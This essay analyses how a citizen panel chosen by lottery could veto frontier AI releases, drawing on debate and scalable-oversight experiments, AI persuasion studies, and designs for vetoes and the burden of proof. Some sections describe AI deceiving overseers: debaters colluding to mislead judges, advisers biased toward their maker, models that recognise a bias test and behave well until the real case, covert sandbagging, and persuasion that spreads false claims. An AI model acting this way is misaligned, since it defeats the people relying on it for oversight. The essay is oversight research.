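Trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, are valuable mainly to competitors. AI companies worry that evaluators will take ideas to a rival, and have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. A lay panel poses less of this risk than a team of experts, because a randomly chosen nurse or bus driver is much less likely to work for another developer next year and might not recognise a valuable idea. Courts routinely handle trade secrets by limiting who may read a document and punishing anyone who leaks it.

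Dangerous information is harder to protect because if a panel member posts working instructions for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, a fine can't make them secret again. But members rarely need the instructions. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, they need to know how often the attack worked, how much skill it took and what harm it could do, and an expert can tell them that without showing them the method.

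The panel may also encounter state secrets, such as an intelligence agency's information about who is trying to steal a model. Seeing these normally requires security clearance. Vetting can take months, as it did for Huawei's inspectors, and it would exclude some of the people drawn by lottery and deter others. The panel might then no longer resemble the population, which was a main reason for using a lottery.

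Criminal courts sometimes trust randomly selected people with state secrets. In the United States, jurors can see classified evidence without security clearance. In 2015 a London jury acquitted Erol Incedal of preparing a terrorist attack after hearing much of the evidence in secret, and the judge forbade the jurors to reveal it. English prosecutors can ask for checks on jurors in such trials, but these are much lighter than the vetting of intelligence officers.

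Giving more people access raises the chance of a leak. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, a panel of twenty has an 18% chance of at least one leak, compared with 4% for four staff. A company that objected on these grounds would have to explain why the panel was a special danger when many of its employees already knew the secret.

### Cleared staff, summaries and closed hearings

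Relying on a few cleared staff is quick and limits access, but the staff can't share all their reasons. It would help to include a statement like the one at the top of METR's reports, which discloses whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions that the text does not mention. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important, but they know that somebody outside the company has seen the missing parts.

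Summaries give panel members something they can discuss openly. American judges can let the government replace a classified document with a summary, provided the accused can defend themselves about as well as with the original. The judge reads both versions, and a panel would need somebody to do the same, because an unchecked summary written by the company would be no better than a company briefing. Summaries also lose detail. For intellectual property reasons, OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. A paraphrase can easily make an agent sound more or less deceptive than it was.

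In a closed hearing, panel members see the evidence and can question the people who produced it. But they can't fully explain their decision to anyone else, and no journalist or outside scientist can point out a mistake. The company's opponents also need a representative there. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with clearance who challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it. Once the advocates have seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. An advocate before an AI panel would have a similar difficulty consulting experts, since a security researcher who could spot the flaw in a test would need clearance before the advocate could describe the test.

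These methods work better together. The whole panel could rely on summaries, while three members read the originals and tell the others whether the summaries are fair. Those three would be drawn by lot after the company has handed over its files. If each person has the same 1% risk of leaking, the chance of a leak from the three would be about 3%. They could tell whether a summary had left out a date, a dissent or an embarrassing email, but they would need a specialist's help to notice that an important technical detail was missing.

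## AI systems as advisers to non-expert judges

Panel members who suspect that a summary leaves out an important technical detail could ask an AI model about it. A model costs far less than a specialist and can read in minutes what would take a person weeks to read. It could explain a test, check the company's figures or argue against a release. But even the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could check only part of what their AI agents read for them, and lay members could check even less. Researchers have long studied how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They have tested one proposal, called debate, with human judges.

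### How a debate could favour the truth

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 and argued that it would reward honesty if lying is harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose a company's model tells a panel that the safeguards held in all 1,300 records of a long test, far more than the members could read. If the claim is false, an opposing model only has to find one record in which the safeguards failed and quote a few lines, which the panel can read in a minute. The company's model might reply that the lines come from an abandoned test, and the panel would then only have to settle that much smaller question. A model that expects its opponent to find such a record has a reason not to make the false claim.

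This works only if the opposing model has the same records, like the informants in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, and the panel knows that the quotation is genuine. Even then, some false claims have no single flaw to quote. For example, a prediction that a model will give criminals little help may be badly wrong even though no single record contradicts it. In a long argument, a mistake may be too hard for either debater to find. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also points out that advanced models might work together to deceive the judge.

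### Debates about stories the judge had not read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea mainly with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people took part, most of them from New York University's debating team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story or look up the answer, but saw short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In other sessions, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

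When the debaters and advisers were human, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the humans, debate lost its advantage (78% for debates and 80% for one adviser). GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than the humans did and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges often recognized those answers as wrong without an opponent's help.

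An opponent could quote crucial evidence that a judge fails to get from a single adviser. This failure occurred in 52% of the wrong verdicts that judges reached after hearing one human adviser. But in 38% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one AI adviser and 88% with a debate. The figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

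These judges lacked facts rather than skill, since most people could have answered the questions with the story in front of them. The experiments therefore tested a remedy for information asymmetry and provide little evidence about expertise asymmetry. The experiments also relied on genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. A panel would similarly need a way to confirm that a quotation from a test record is authentic.

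### Debates about science

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used questions that are hard for non-experts. GPT-4o debated claims about COVID-19 before 68 people, half of whom held sceptical views on the subject. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate, but fell from 61% to 60% after they heard from a single AI adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports results from 507 laypeople who judged little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. About half of the judges began with a false belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate and fell from 51% to 49% after advice from a single adviser. The gain from debate is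 statistically significant. But with about a hundred people in each of the five conditions, the margin of error is around ten points, so 58% is not clearly better than guessing.

| Experiment with human judges | Before, or without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
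| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to show why accuracy after a debate ranges from 58% to 88%. Still, the high scores on stories hidden from the judges are a poor guide to how well a panel would judge a dispute about Astra's biology tests.

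Groups did somewhat better than individuals when members voted after the debate without discussing it. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Small groups that discussed the debate for a few minutes were no more accurate afterward (63% before and 62% after). A discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, didn't help people significantly either. Longer discussions might work better, as in the Arizona juries, where members who understood the evidence explained it to the others. But a panel loses little by having its members record a vote before they talk.

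### One good adviser or two opposed ones

In the Rahman experiment, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions in which the single adviser was defending the truth, and in 37% of those in which it was not. Debate gave 70%. If an adviser defends the truth in a share p of cases, its judges will be right in

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

of them, which is more than 0.70 once p is above about 0.7. A panel whose adviser was right 90% of the time would therefore do better to hear that adviser alone (79%) than to hold a debate. This is only a rough estimate, because judges who knew that their adviser was usually right would probably trust it more.

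Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people checked the model's answers by searching online, and became more confident in those answers even when the model was wrong. Letting a panel look things up therefore does not guarantee that it will catch an adviser's mistakes.

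In the Carro experiment, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google picked the right statement 85–93% of the time before reading any debate, unless the researchers had told them to hold a particular belief. Human judges would have been right much more often if they had copied one of these models instead of deciding for themselves after a debate, which is a further reason to ask what a debate adds. But the questions were about published science, which was probably in the models' training data, whereas a company's private test records would be new to them.

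An adviser's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how reliable it is on questions where it has a stake in the answer. A company's model could be right about 95% of scientific questions and still mislead the panel about whether to release its successor. Debate is mainly useful in such cases, where panel members can't assume that their adviser is trying to help them.

### Objections that someone can check

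A panel may not need a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was correct. Adding a critic helped in three of five combinations of models and had no effect in the other two. A single criticism, with no further exchange, produced almost all of the benefit. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the other two combinations, judges treated the criticism as testimony and did much less checking than without a critic.

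The results cover only five combinations, all with AI judges, so they are weak evidence about people, but the procedure would suit a lay panel. The panel could ask a model for its three strongest objections to a release, each citing a specific record, and have its technical staff read those records. Members would then not have to decide which of two fluent models to believe.

AI advisers could also try to resolve their disagreements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. A lay panel may be more like the weak judges. But if both advisers made the same mistake or had the same loyalty, the panel would hear only that they agreed.

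### Models that out-persuade experts

All of these methods put members in contact with very persuasive systems. A team led from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute studied text conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In most of them, an AI model or a human persuader argued for a position on British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI shifted people's opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for the debaters. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give to charity.

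AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. AI models answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

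A serious problem with using AI to explain evidence is that panel members may feel well taught when they have learned something false. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a panel would have voted by then. A limit on how much and how fast an AI adviser writes would be easy to enforce and would remove much of its persuasive advantage.

The people in that study heard only one side. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent makes judges immune to manipulation. In the study, 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, extra length or faulty logic, which moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side. Some of the manipulative debaters accused the real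 culprit and others an innocent suspect, so the manipulation could push judges towards the wrong verdict as easily as the right one. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so manipulation by an ordinary debater might have less effect.

A vote would make this problem worse, because voting amplifies a bias that members share, even though it cancels out mistakes that differ from member to member. In an evenly balanced case, an 8.6-point shift would give the manipulative side about 59% of individual votes. If 21 members voted independently, that side would win a majority about 79% of the time.

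### Whether skill helps true and false claims equally

The benefits of persuasive skill seem to depend on whether anyone can rebut an argument with evidence. Khan and colleagues generated many arguments and picked the most persuasive. In debates, this helped correct answers more than wrong ones, so AI judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, it helped wrong answers more, and accuracy fell.

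True claims are still somewhat more persuasive than false ones when no opponent responds. In the Rahman experiment, a single adviser who was right persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while one who was wrong persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. That gap is too small to protect a panel that hears only from the company.

### An adviser built by the company under review

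When a company asks to release its best model, that model may also be the most capable adviser available. The company could instruct it to describe the release favourably, or its training might give it an unintended bias. Elasky and colleagues mention earlier research in which AI judges tended to favour their own answers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could give one side of a contest an advantage just by deciding which positions their models will argue. If a panel used the company's servers, its questions might also reveal its suspicions to the company.

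The panel's staff could test an adviser for bias by writing 100 reports that each contain a known flaw, attributing half to the adviser's maker and half to a rival, and counting the flaws it finds in each half. If it found 35 of 50 in its maker's reports and 45 of 50 in the rival's, the difference would probably not be due to chance. But a model might recognise the test and behave well until the real case. Even OpenAI doubted that it could catch Astra sandbagging covertly, and a panel's staff would be unlikely to do better.

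A rival has less reason to build a model that protects the company, although the rival may want a delay or a lenient precedent. The company could also reasonably object if the panel sent its confidential records to a competitor's servers.

The panel could avoid this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. No company could change the model during a case, and outside researchers could test an identical copy. But the company under review may have trained the model. OpenAI, for example, released the gpt-oss models, which Elasky and colleagues used in one of their combinations.

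Open-weight models may also be weaker advisers. Adding a critic helped in only one of the three open-weight combinations that Elasky and colleagues tried. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models, including open-weight ones, as checkers of other models' answers. The best three checkers made 60–65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. An adviser with the same tendency might accept a company's false claims.

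Consulting models from several companies makes it harder for any one company to control the advice. In the Carro experiment, groups of seven AI judges that mixed models from three companies became more accurate after discussing a debate (from 58% to 64%), while groups made up of one model did not (from 51% to 48%). In the single-model groups, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. In the mixed groups, they were more likely to give up a wrong one. The judges in the mixed groups also had different invented personalities, which may explain part of the difference. Models from different companies are still not fully independent, because they were trained on much of the same text.

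The panel could combine these remedies. An open-weight model could search the confidential files on the panel's own computers, and models from two rival companies could argue over a summary of its findings while staff checked their quotations against the files. This would make it difficult for any single company to steer the advice. But none of the models could reveal the developer's 300 longer tests if the developer had never handed them over.

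## Designing a veto for people who cannot check the evidence

Even a panel with good staff and well-chosen AI advisers will block some safe models and let some dangerous ones through. It can still do more good than harm, depending on how often it makes each kind of mistake and how serious the consequences are.

### When an imperfect panel is worth having

Let q be the chance that a proposed release is unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model causes a loss L, and blocking a safe one causes a loss C, which includes what its users would have gained. The panel blocks a share h of unsafe releases and a share f of safe ones. The average loss per release is then:

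- qL if every model gets approval automatically
- (1 − q)C if every model gets a refusal automatically
- q(1 − h)L + (1 − q)fC if the panel decides

Comparing the third line with the first shows that the panel beats automatic approval if qhL is greater than (1 − q)fC, meaning that the harm it prevents exceeds the benefit it destroys. Comparing the third line with the second shows that the panel beats automatic refusal if q(1 − h)L is less than (1 − q)(1 − f)C, meaning that the harm it lets through is less than the benefit it lets through.

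Suppose one release in ten is unsafe, and the panel blocks 70% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones. If a mistaken block causes a loss of 1 (C = 1) and an unsafe release causes a loss of 5 (L = 5), the average loss is 0.5 with automatic approval, 0.9 with automatic refusal and 0.42 with the panel. If L is 20, the losses are 2, 0.9 and 0.87. The panel has the lowest loss in both cases, but in the second it beats automatic refusal by only 0.03. If the hearing itself added more than that to the loss, automatic refusal would be better.

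Dividing both conditions by (1 − q)C shows that the panel beats both automatic rules only if

f ÷ h < qL ÷ ((1 − q)C) < (1 − f) ÷ (1 − h).

A range exists between the two ends only if h is greater than f. A panel that blocks safe and unsafe models equally often is therefore never better than both rules, whatever is at stake. A panel that can barely tell them apart is useful only within a narrow range.

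| Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked | Values of L for which the panel beats both rules (q = 0.1, C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 50% | 40% | 7.2 to 10.8 |
| 70% | 30% | 3.9 to 21 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 to 81 |

h can exceed f even if members don't understand the evidence. Suppose they block a model only if the company fails to produce its test records on time, and that this happens with 40% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. With L at 5, this crude rule gives a loss of 0.39, slightly better than the panel's 0.42. With L at 20, the loss rises to 1.29 because the rule misses 60% of unsafe models.

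The value of q also depends on the company's own screening, because it covers only models that the company wants to release. If the company's staff have already stopped half of the unsafe models and 5% of the safe ones, q falls from 10% to about 5.5%. With L at 5, the panel would then prevent 0.19 of harm per release and destroy 0.28 of benefit, a net loss. L would have to exceed about 7.3 for the panel to help. This is a fair argument for leaving the decision to a company that screens its models well, but outsiders can't easily find out which companies do.

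### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows these numbers for frontier models. Experts disagree widely about L, and a single figure doesn't distinguish between reparable and irreparable damage. If a rival is about to release a similar model, blocking this one prevents only part of the harm. The panel's accuracy is also hard to measure, because nobody learns whether a blocked model would have caused trouble. Staff could estimate h and f by testing practice panels on the files of older models whose record is known, or on files with a serious flaw added.

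The most serious omission is that the company adapts what it submits. If the panel vetoes 70% of unsafe models (h) and 30% of safe ones (f), an unsafe model has a 30% chance of approval and a safe one has a 70% chance. For a release worth $100 million, making an unsafe model safe would therefore gain the company $40 million on average, which is (h − f) times the value of the release. But the company would gain just as much by making the unsafe model look safe to the panel, for example by choosing a gentler test. The veto therefore improves safety only to the extent that making a model safe costs less than making it look safe.

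If the company chooses cosmetic changes, h falls. With L at 5, the panel is worse than automatic approval if it blocks fewer than 54% of unsafe models.

If the company chooses real repairs, q falls, and the panel may get no credit for it. Suppose the prospect of a veto halves the share of unsafe releases to 5%. With L at 5, the average loss is 0.36, compared with 0.5 if there had never been a panel. But a critic looking only at the models the panel received would calculate that approving all of them would have led to an average loss of 0.25, and conclude that the panel does harm.

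### McCormick's People's Tribunate

The best-known modern design for a veto held by ordinary citizens is the People's Tribunate of John McCormick, a political theorist at the University of Chicago. He based it on the tribunes of ancient Rome, officials from outside the aristocracy who could block the Senate's resolutions. He first described it as a hypothetical amendment to the US Constitution in *Contain the Wealthy and Patrol the Magistrates* (2006) and developed it in a 2011 book.

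The Tribunate would have 51 members, chosen by lottery for one year. The wealthiest 10% of households could not take part. In the first version, this excluded anyone with a household net worth above $345,000, according to The Hook's *Machiavellian*. Members would discuss government business five days a week and receive a year's salary. According to Equality by Lot (2011), they could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision during their term by majority vote. They could also call one national referendum and begin impeachment proceedings against one federal official from each branch.

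McCormick's argument for giving ordinary citizens a veto is mainly about motives. *Machiavellian Democracy* takes from Machiavelli the idea that the rich and powerful want to dominate others, while most people want only to avoid being dominated. McCormick does not claim that ordinary citizens know more. *Must Realists Be Pessimists About Democracy?* (Arlen and Rossi, 2020) quotes his concession that they have a more "elongated learning curve" than elites in seeing what will help or harm them.

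This makes the Tribunate a useful model for overseeing an AI company that might put revenue before public safety. It is less useful when the company is sincerely wrong about what its AI can do, because overseers with better motives than the company's would not notice the mistake unless somebody showed it to them.

The most distinctive feature is the ration of one veto of each kind a year, which limits the damage a bad panel can do. It also makes the decision easier, because members only have to choose which release worries them most rather than judge whether each one is safe enough. But Vermeule points out in *Power to the People* that elites can get around the ration by passing two bad laws, knowing that one will survive.

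Frontier AI has the same problem even if nobody plans anything. If there are 20 releases a year and each has a 10% chance of being unsafe, about 61% of years will have at least two unsafe releases. A panel with one veto a year that used it in March could not block another release in April, and developers would know this. A better rule might limit the number of final blocks but not short suspensions, or allow further blocks with a larger majority.

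The plan is weakest on expert advice. McCormick expects specialists to brief the members on complicated proposals, and Vermeule worries that elites would co-opt the specialists instead of the members. According to Vermeule, McCormick's brief answer is that the experts should be as non-partisan as possible. Vermeule finds this unconvincing because both parties can share an elite bias. AI has the same problem, since a specialist with no political loyalties may still hope to work for a developer. McCormick's scheme needs hired staff, opposing advocates and rights to documents, like those of a court or a well-funded council.

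Other theorists have revised the design. Arlen and Rossi would create five assemblies and double the term to two years so that members could build expertise. Four of the assemblies would each get a veto every year over a separate field, such as lobbying or media ownership. The longer term might help members assess technical evidence, but it would also give lobbyists and staff twice as long to influence them. Prinz and Westphal (2024), in *The Tribunate as a Realist Democratic Innovation*, would drop the wealth test and draw members from the whole population, because wealth is only one of the divisions between ordinary people and those with concentrated power. An AI panel could use a narrower test that excludes people who work for a developer or own a substantial stake in one.

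*Why don't philosophers propose institutional reforms?* would replace the veto with a power to call a referendum on repealing a law, and dismiss all the tribunes after three failed referendums. A referendum would be far too slow for a model release, and voters would know less than the panel. The penalty is easier to adapt, since the panel could be replaced if a second panel reversed three of its blocks, although members might then become too timid to block anything.

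Special institutions for ordinary people can also fail altogether if elites capture them. Bagg (2021) reviews Camila Vergara's plan for local councils that could veto national decisions in *Do we need an anti-oligarchic constitution?* He objects that she gives no reason to think wealthy elites would find the councils harder to capture than parliaments, and notes that oligarchs eventually captured the Roman tribunate.

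### Who loses if the evidence is unclear

Members will often finish a hearing without knowing whom to believe. Whoever bears the burden of proof then loses.

Where the burden of proof should lie depends on the stakes. If members think a model has probability p of being unsafe, the expected loss is pL from releasing it and (1 − p)C from blocking it, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe model and C is the loss from blocking a safe one. Blocking is better if p is greater than C ÷ (L + C). With C at 1, that threshold is 17% when L is 5 and about 5% when L is 20. One release in ten is unsafe in this example, so a panel that has learned nothing about the model should approve it in the first case and block it in the second.

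Suppose members reach a clear view in 60% of cases, are right in 80% of those, and remain undecided in the rest.

| Who bears the burden | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked | Average loss, L = 5 | Average loss, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 88% | 52% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| The opponents | 48% | 12% | 0.37 | 1.15 |

The same people hearing the same evidence do well or badly depending on which side has the burden of proof. If it is on the wrong side, they do worse than one of the automatic rules would (0.5 for approving everything when L is 5, and 0.9 for refusing everything when L is 20). Lawmakers should therefore set the burden by the kind of model. A company might have to prove that a model with Critical abilities is safe, while opponents would have to prove that a minor update is dangerous.

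American law treats medicines and dietary supplements in roughly these two ways. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while under a 1994 law the government has to show that a supplement is unsafe before removing it from the market. The Food and Drug Administration proposed restrictions on ephedra, a stimulant sold for weight loss, in 1997 but did not ban it until 2004.

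The burden of proof also affects what each side does before the hearing. A company that has to prove safety can't gain by leaving a question unanswered, but its opponents can win just by creating doubt, which may be easy if members give too much weight to any disagreement between experts. If the opponents bear the burden, the company gains from confusion and from withholding its records. Since the company holds most of the evidence, there is a good case for making it prove at least the facts that only it can know, such as which tests it ran.

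### Suspending a release or blocking it for good

Under McCormick's veto, Congress could propose a vetoed law again after a year, according to Arlen and Rossi. Similarly, the British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot stop them.

A suspension reduces the loss from a mistaken block, but it protects people only if someone uses the delay to fix unsafe models. In the original example, suppose suspending a safe model causes a fifth of the loss that a final block would. If companies fix half of the unsafe models during the delay and release the rest unchanged, the average loss with L at 5 is 0.38, slightly better than with final blocks (0.42). If they fix none, it is 0.55, which is worse than having no panel. With L at 20, the loss is 1.35 even if they fix half, so final blocks are better for the most dangerous models.

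The Cambridge moratorium on genetic engineering was productive because a board used the time to question witnesses and write conditions. A panel could similarly attach a task to each suspension, such as having an outside laboratory repeat the long tests.

The veto also needs a rule for resubmission. If a company can bring the same unsafe model to three new panels in turn, and each has an independent 70% chance of blocking it, there is a 66% chance that at least one panel will approve it. With L at 20, the average loss rises from 0.87 to 1.34. The company should have to show what has changed in the model or the evidence before it gets another hearing.

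### Reviewing every release or waiting for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) distinguishes two ways for a legislature to watch government agencies. With "police patrols", the legislature examines agencies on its own initiative to find problems. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and relies on them to do so. They argued that Congress was less neglectful than it looked, because it sensibly preferred fire alarms, which took less of its time and effort.

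Political scientists still disagree about how well either method works against experts. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe two groups. One assumes that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to abandoning it. The other assumes that oversight is enough to deal with the problem. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) add that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, and often use hearings on complaints to look good to interest groups and voters. Members of a panel chosen by lottery have no voters to impress, but they may still prefer famous cases to more important ones.

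Alarms can improve a panel's decisions as well as save its time. Suppose people complain about 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and the panel is as accurate as before on the cases it hears. It would review only 15% of releases. With L at 5, the average loss would be 0.32, which is lower than if the panel reviewed everything, because most safe models would skip review and so couldn't be blocked by mistake. The average loss would rise to 1.19 with L at 20, which is worse than automatic refusal, because too many unsafe models would go unreviewed.

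For frontier AI, it is probably optimistic to assume that people would complain about 60% of unsafe models, because future victims don't know they will be harmed, and the employees and outside evaluators who could raise the alarm may have something to lose by speaking. If people complained about only 20%, the loss with L at 5 would be 0.46.

Rival developers would complain more readily, though not always for good reasons. An established AI company could use complaints to delay a newcomer, much as entrenched interests, according to Boston Review (2025), use the many veto points in American government to stop popular reforms.

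A mixed trigger would suit these models better than either method alone. Every release of a Critical model could go to the panel automatically, while releases of lesser models would go only after a complaint from someone on a broad list that includes employees. The panel could also pick a few of the remaining releases at random, so a company could not be sure of avoiding review even if it had kept every potential complainant uninformed.

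### How many votes should block a model

The Tribunate decides by simple majority, which is not always the best rule, even though it seems fair. Suppose a panel has 21 members who vote independently, and each is right only 55% of the time.

| Votes needed to block | Unsafe models blocked | Safe models blocked | Average loss, L = 5 | Average loss, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 21 | 99% | 90% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
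| 11 of 21 | 68% | 32% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 14 of 21 | 20% | 4% | 0.44 | 1.64 |

When L is 20, a third of the members should be enough to block a model, and requiring a simple majority would do slightly worse than refusing every model. When L is 5, a two-thirds rule is slightly better than a majority. The voting threshold and the burden of proof have much the same effect, so lawmakers should set them together. Otherwise, a panel might need 14 members to be convinced of a danger beyond reasonable doubt, and it would almost never block anything.

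A larger panel would also help. With 51 members of the same ability, a simple majority would block about 76% of unsafe models and 24% of safe ones. But real members hear the same witnesses and talk to each other, so they will make many of the same mistakes. Neither a larger panel nor a different threshold reliably corrects those.

### Giving reasons

Unlike most juries, an AI panel should probably explain its decisions, because a company that doesn't know why it lost can't fix the problem. Written reasons would also show a court whether the panel had relied on something outside its remit, such as dislike of the company's founder.

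Giving reasons for a decision is harder for a group than for a single judge. Suppose the law lets a panel block a model either because the testing was inadequate or because the company broke its security rules. Seven of 21 members believe only the first, seven believe only the second, and seven believe neither. Two-thirds of the panel would block the model, even though two-thirds reject each reason for doing so. The law has to say whether members vote on the outcome or on each ground separately. It could also require the panel to publish the count for each ground.

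A duty to give reasons also shifts power to whoever can write or attack them. Spanish juries have to explain briefly why they found the facts proved. In 1997 one jury acquitted Mikel Otegi of killing two police officers, and a higher court annulled the verdict because the explanation was inadequate. A developer's lawyers could look for similar weaknesses in laypeople's written reasons for a block. If the panel's staff wrote the reasons instead, the staff might gradually start to shape the decisions.

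A short form would reduce both risks. Members could state on it which question the company failed to answer, which evidence they relied on and what would change their minds. A court could check that they had addressed these points without reweighing the evidence.

### Deadlines

A panel that takes six months to review every model has a veto in effect, even if it never votes. A deadline prevents this, but the law must also say whether a model is approved or blocked if the panel misses the deadline. The US Constitution uses both defaults. The reference article *Veto Power* explains that a bill becomes law if the president does nothing with it for ten days, not counting Sundays, but dies if Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return.

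If the panel's silence counts as approval, the company benefits from delivering its records late and in a mess. If silence counts as refusal, opponents benefit from delay, and so does a panel that wants to avoid blame. American merger law offers a partial solution. Large companies usually have to wait 30 days before merging, but if the authorities ask for more information, the wait generally lasts until 30 days after both companies have supplied it. If the panel's deadline likewise ran from the day the records were complete, an AI company would have a reason to hand them over quickly. Someone independent would have to certify that day, because the panel might otherwise keep asking for more.

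The panel could also decide in stages. Sitaraman's *Four Changes in the Day-to-Day Work of Congress* suggests giving Congress 30 days to decide whether to respond to a Supreme Court ruling, and a committee another 30 to propose a change to the law. That would have been too slow for Astra. A panel might have one week to decide whether to hear a case and three to decide it, if its members and staff were already in place.

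Even a four-week review causes trouble if the model changes in the meantime. If every change restarted the deadline, the panel would never finish, but if no change did, a company could win approval for a tightly restricted version and then loosen the restrictions. The approval could cover a named model with named safeguards, and lapse if the company weakened a safeguard or if an outside test showed a large gain in a dangerous ability. The panel would also need the power to suspend a model after release. This would work fairly well for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded.

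### Whether such a veto is arbitrary

Critics can accept all these calculations and still object that a veto is arbitrary if its holders don't understand the evidence. The calculations concern averages, but a company whose model is blocked wants to know what was wrong with that model. Telling the company that panels like this one are right more often than chance is a poor answer, especially if the block costs it hundreds of millions of dollars.

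Defenders reply that the veto forces powerful people to justify themselves in public. They argue that the panel doesn't need a better analysis than the company's, as long as it can say it is not yet convinced and its doubts have consequences. *Constituency Juries* relies on the same mix of regular questioning and a power to punish. When the French politician Ségolène Royal suggested a similar idea in 2006, her rivals compared it to the people's courts of Mao and Pol Pot, and she withdrew it within a week. In a poll, 59% supported the idea and 34% opposed it. This suggests that politicians disliked having to answer to citizens, but it isn't evidence that citizens would have judged them well.

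Public justification helps most when people outside the panel can use it. If OpenAI had to explain in an open hearing, rather than a closed one, why it thought its browser test was representative, outside security researchers could point out a mistake before the vote. The panel would contribute by compelling the explanation and waiting for the replies.

But the reply doesn't justify a veto that is unrelated to safety. If h equals f, the company gains nothing by making its model safer, and it has no reason to explain itself carefully because the explanation won't affect the members' decision. Hiring a more likeable presenter would help it more. The veto has to depend on a test that members can judge and that dangerous models are more likely to fail, such as whether the company answered its critics' questions and let an independent tester check the answers.
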